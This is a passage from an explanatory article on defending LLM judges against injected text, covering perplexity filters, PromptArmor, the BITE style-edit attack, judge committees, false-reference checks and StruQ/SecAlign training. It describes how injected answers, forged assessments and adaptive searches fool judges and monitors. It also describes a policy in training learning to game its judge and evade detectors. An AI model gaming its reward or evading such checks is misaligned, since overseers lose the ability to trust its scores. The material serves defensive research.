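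Zheng and colleagues tried a windowed filter on the null model, using GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to compute perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest value found in the baseline model's answers, so that the filter wouldn't flag any of them. The hand-written forgery stayed below the threshold, probably because headings and field names are fairly predictable. A lower threshold might catch the forgery, but it would also reject some honest answers.

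In known-answer detection, the operator gives a model a secret word, followed by the answer under test, and asks it to repeat the word and ignore the answer. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the answer has probably diverted it, so the operator flags the answer. This method suits injected text that makes a model abandon its task. But JudgeDeceiver's text only has to make one label more likely in a comparison, and a model could be swayed this way and still repeat the secret word. Shi and colleagues found both this method and perplexity filters insufficient against JudgeDeceiver.

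Retokenisation splits some words into smaller tokens than usual, so the judge might receive "br" and "ead" instead of "bread". A string that an attacker found by searching over tokens may then stop working, because the judge no longer receives the same tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues report that retokenisation and detectors based on language models each improved protection.

But retokenisation leaves the meaning of the text intact, so a fake review or an invented requirement can still sway the judge. The judge also has to read honest answers in unfamiliar pieces, which could make it less accurate. An attacker who knows about the defence could run the search on split tokens from the start.

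### What a detector's mistakes cost

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers contain injected text, and a detector flags 60 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 12 attacks and about 100 honest answers, so only about one in nine flagged answers will contain an attack.

Detection is easier on a leaderboard because each developer submits hundreds of answers. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 8 answers in an honest submission of 805. If a developer injected text into every answer and the detector caught only 10 percent of them, it would still flag about 80. The operator could therefore spot the submission even with a detector that misses most individual attacks. This works less well if the developer injects text into only a few answers.

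### Filtering search results in eight languages

Some detectors remove suspicious text as well as finding it. In PromptArmor, a language model deletes anything that looks like an injection before the judge reads the text. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested PromptArmor on two open models that labelled passages by relevance to a search query.

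The injected text was in English or one of seven other languages, including Russian, Swahili and Vietnamese. Some of it gave the judge instructions. The rest contained no instructions, only the search phrase itself, a reworded version of it, or distracting text that resembled a natural passage but was irrelevant to the search.

The table shows how often the judges rated passages as more relevant than human assessors had. Each range runs from the least to the most effective language.

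| Text added to the passage | gpt-oss-20b, no filter | gpt-oss-20b, filter | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | not reported | 26% | not reported |
| Instruction | 18–69% | 19–25% | 31–62% | 28–30% |
| Search phrase | 25–31% | 19–21% | 30–38% | 28–30% |
| Reworded search phrase | not reported | 19–23% | not reported | 27–32% |
| Distracting text | not reported | 18–24% | not reported | 28–35% |

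The filter removed most of the effect of instructions in every language. To do the same, a list of forbidden words such as "ignore" would need entries for every language an attacker might use.

Text without instructions was harder to filter. The standard version of PromptArmor usually left copied search phrases in place because it didn't classify them as injections. After Vo and colleagues changed it to look for such phrases, it removed nearly all of them but missed some reworded ones. With the filter on, Qwen3-32B made errors up to 35 percent of the time when passages contained distracting text, nine percentage points above the rate for unaltered passages. The distracting text had little effect on gpt-oss-20b.

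It isn't clear which version of the filter produced the rates in the table. Vo and colleagues also give slightly lower baselines (19 and 23 percent) elsewhere, so differences of a few points don't mean much. The judges labelled one passage at a time, so the study doesn't show whether the same text would win a comparison.

The filter also sometimes removed or altered legitimate content when a passage had no clear injection. gpt-oss-20b rated 3 percent of passages too low without injected text or a filter, and 4 to 8 percent of passages with injected text too low after filtering. A filter that rewrites answers is therefore risky when a judge compares them, because the judge could reject a good answer for a fault that the filter introduced. Flagging the answer for a closer look avoids this.

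### Style edits leave nothing to remove

An attacker can also change an answer's style without adding any false claim or irrelevant text. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called BITE that learns which style edits raise a particular judge's scores. It chooses from eight kinds of edit, such as a change in length or tone, and uses a helper model to rewrite the answer with the aim of keeping its meaning. The judge then scores the new version, and the attack uses the change in score to choose the next edit.

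At each step, BITE picks the edit *b* with the highest value of

x·θ_b + α √(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

Here *x* is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer, and x·θ_b is the predicted gain from the edit. The second part is larger for edits that BITE has seldom tried on similar answers, so BITE tries them more often. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. The attacker needs only the judge's scores or verdicts, not its weights or probabilities. In the main experiments, BITE had 25 attempts per answer.

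BITE raised the judge's score for more than 65 percent of answers, usually by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. This success rate counts any increase, so it doesn't measure how often the answer would beat a rival. The five judges included o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The attack also improved the answers' results in comparisons, even though Yang and colleagues averaged the verdicts from both answer orders.

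Much of the gain came from trying many versions and keeping the best. On research papers, BITE raised DeepSeek-R1's average score from 5.67 to 7.63, while randomly chosen edits raised it to 7.31. Some of the increase could be luck, since the highest of 25 scores from an inconsistent judge will usually beat the first even if the edits do nothing. Some edits may also have earned higher scores legitimately by making the answers clearer.

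The standard defence is style control. An operator estimates how much features such as length and headings affect a judge's scores, then subtracts that effect. AlpacaEval corrects for length in a similar way. Style control barely changed the scores of BITE's answers, and a version that allowed for non-linear effects did no better. BITE's edits seem to have exploited preferences that these features don't capture.

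Edits tuned to one judge mostly failed on others, which suggests that using several judges would be a better defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores. But all five judges scored longer answers and italics higher, so using several judges wouldn't cancel those biases. An operator can also limit how often outsiders get a score from the judge, because BITE needs those scores to learn.

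### Asking for more than one verdict

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* recommends a committee of judges for attacks that work through content, because filters mainly detect commands. How well a committee works depends on how easily text that sways one judge also sways the others, and on how the operator combines their verdicts.

Suppose an attacker's text always sways the first of three judges and has an equal, independent chance of swaying each of the other two. The table shows how often the text would win under two rules.

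| Chance of swaying each other judge | Attacker wins a majority | Attacker wins all three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

A majority vote gives little protection against text that transfers well between models. ToolHijacker's descriptions, for example, usually worked on closed models that weren't used to find them. Requiring all three judges to agree is safer, but ordinary disagreements will then leave many comparisons undecided. An operator can record these as ties or have a person read them.

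A committee of three judges costs about three times as much as one judge if their prices are similar. The judges should come from different developers, because models that learn from one another's outputs may share weaknesses. An adaptive attacker can still search for text that sways several judges at once by testing it on the same models or similar ones, which is a good reason to keep at least one judge secret.

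Judging again with the answers in swapped order doubles the number of calls and did little against JudgeDeceiver or the null model. Scoring each answer separately protects the other answers' scores, but attackers can still raise their own, which Raina et al. found easier than winning a comparison.

### Judging an answer against a false reference

When a question has a known correct answer, an operator can check whether the judge is using that answer. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* by having the judge mark each answer twice, once against the correct reference and once against a deliberately false one. A correct answer with no injected text should pass only the first check, while an answer containing text that makes the judge approve anything should pass both.

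Let E(q, r, a) be 1 if the judge accepts answer *r* to question *q* when the reference is *a*, and 0 if it rejects it. With ã as the false reference, the rule is:

- E(q, r, a) = 0: wrong answer
- E(q, r, a) = 1 and E(q, r, ã) = 0: correct answer
- E(q, r, a) = 1 and E(q, r, ã) = 1: attack

For example, the correct reference for a question about the name of a singer's backing group is "The Athenians", and the false one might be "Penguin". An answer that names the Athenians shouldn't pass when the judge's reference is "Penguin".

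Liu, Kondo and colleagues call an attack "blind" if, for a given question and submitted answer, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the reference. In their experiments, the attacker reworded the question instead of answering it. When asked which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, the attacker submitted another version of the same question.

They tested 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer and a reworded question, so there were 600 of each kind. The table shows how many of each the judges accepted as correct.

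| Judge | Reworded questions, one check | Reworded questions, both checks | Correct answers, one check | Correct answers, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

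GPT-4o accepted 95.8 percent of the reworded questions with the standard check alone. With both checks, it accepted 2 of the 600 and flagged 571 as attacks. It also wrongly flagged 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so 571 of its 592 flags were right. That gives a precision of 96.5 percent (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 95.2 percent (the share of attacks it flagged). The F1 score combines the two:

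F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 95.8%

It is a coincidence that this matches the percentage of reworded questions that passed the standard check.

With GPT-4o, the method needed only one extra call for each answer that passed the first check, and it flagged only about 3 percent of correct answers as attacks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers, so the method is unsuitable for judges that can't reliably follow the instruction to assume a false reference.

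The wording of the two prompts makes these results less impressive. The standard prompt tells the judge to accept an input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. Much of the apparent weakness could therefore come from the prompt, and an operator might fix it by telling the judge to accept only answers that match the reference. The second prompt tells the judge to accept such an input even if it is a paraphrase, so it instructs the judge to recognise this particular attack. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect forged endings, fake assessments or text from an automated search.

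An adaptive attacker could also aim for text that works only some of the time. If injected text makes the judge accept an answer with probability *p*, whichever reference it sees, and the two verdicts are independent, the attack gets through with probability

p(1 − p)

At p = 0.98 this is only about 2 percent, but at p = 0.5 it is 25 percent. An attacker could also tell the judge to approve the answer only when the reference seems sensible. That attack isn't blind, because the verdict depends on the reference, and the judge would easily spot "Penguin" as a fake. More plausible false references would be harder to spot, but they must still clearly differ from the correct answer.

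The method doesn't apply directly to open-ended comparisons because they have no correct reference to replace. A good poem about bread doesn't become wrong when the operator names a completely different poem as the right answer. Improving the rival answer isn't an equivalent test either, since an honest answer can lose to a better one.

An operator could change the question instead. If *q′* is an unrelated question and *r′* is a sound answer to it, the judge should prefer *r′* to an answer about bread:

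J(h, q′, r′, rᵢ, t) = 1

If the bread answer wins in both orders, something other than its content has probably swayed the judge. This would be a good test for the null model, whose text works on every question. It could miss JudgeDeceiver's text, because the attacker optimises that text for one question and it might not work on another. No one seems to have tested this version.

### Training the judge to separate instructions from data

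Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in the parts of a prompt that hold data. StruQ, a method from 2024, uses special tokens to separate the operator's instruction from the data, and ordinary software removes those tokens from anything an outsider supplies. Developers train the model on examples where the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it.

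SecAlign uses similar examples but gives the model a good and a bad response to each. The good response, y⁺, follows the operator's instruction, and the bad one, y⁻, follows the injected instruction. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here π is the probability of a response under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model. For a judge prompt about bread in which Answer 3 contains an order to reply "3", the good response would be "2" and the bad one "3".

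Later work includes a set of open models that Meta trained with a version of SecAlign in 2025, and ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens. No one seems to have published a test of these methods on judges that compare answers. Success on other tasks may not carry over, because a judge has to use the data to reach a verdict. A model can learn to ignore an instruction in Answer 3 and still be swayed by a false claim that Answer 2's author has withdrawn it.

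In the closest evidence from judging, gpt-oss-120b still treated rules that a policy had invented as real, even though OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy. Training on actual judge prompts that contain misleading claims as well as commands might work better. The operator must be able to change the judge's weights, and would need to check that the new judge doesn't penalise honest answers for quoting an instruction.

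### A sequence for a leaderboard

A leaderboard has a limited number of submissions and can afford to check each one. A reasonable sequence is as follows.

1. Put only one outsider's answer in each prompt, beside a fixed answer that the operator trusts, and run both orders.
2. Mark the answers with random markers, tell the judge to treat them as data, and put the request for a verdict last. Use a parser that reads only the judge's final verdict.
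3. Before judging, have software search the submission for passages that repeat across answers, copies of the template's headings, and stretches with unusually high perplexity. Run a separate detector and compare the number of flags with that of other submissions. A person should read anything suspicious, and no filter should rewrite it.
4. Repeat the comparisons with a second, undisclosed judge from another developer, and investigate any submission whose win rate differs greatly between the two.
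5. Compare a sample of the answers with sound answers to unrelated questions.
6. Publish every answer, and limit how often each developer can submit, so that the leaderboard doesn't provide the feedback for a search.

Running two judges on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, with the answers in both orders, would take 3,220 calls, and testing 100 answers on unrelated questions would take another 200. At the benchmark's stated price of under $10 for 805 comparisons, the total would be less than $43 per submission. Paying people to read suspicious answers would probably cost more.

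### A sequence for a reward pipeline

Training produces far more answers than anyone can read, and the policy adapts to whatever determines its reward. The operator therefore has to keep some checks separate from the reward.

1. Use tests or exact matching instead of a judge wherever possible. If a judge has to mark an answer against a known reference, add a check with a false reference.
2. Before training, run an adaptive search against the judge, and include worthless answers and invented criteria as well as commands. Don't use a judge that this search can easily fool.
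3. During training, remove answers with obvious forged structure before the judge compares the rest. In the earlier group of four, removing the injected answer D leaves rewards of 1, ½ and 0 for A, B and C. The best answer's advantage is then 1.22, compared with 0.45 when D stays in.
4. Keep at least one detector and one judge out of the reward, and use them only for monitoring. Removing or penalising answers that a detector flags also favours injected text that the detector misses, so the policy may learn to evade any detector used in training.
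5. Pause training if the reward keeps rising while the separate judge's scores fall. Have people read random answers and the highest-scoring ones at regular intervals even if both scores rise, which is how the researchers behind *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* discovered the forged assessments.
6. If injected text has spread, return to a saved version of the policy from before it appeared and replace or retrain the judge. Adding a filter and continuing from the current version would leave the policy with habits that it could adapt to get past the filter.
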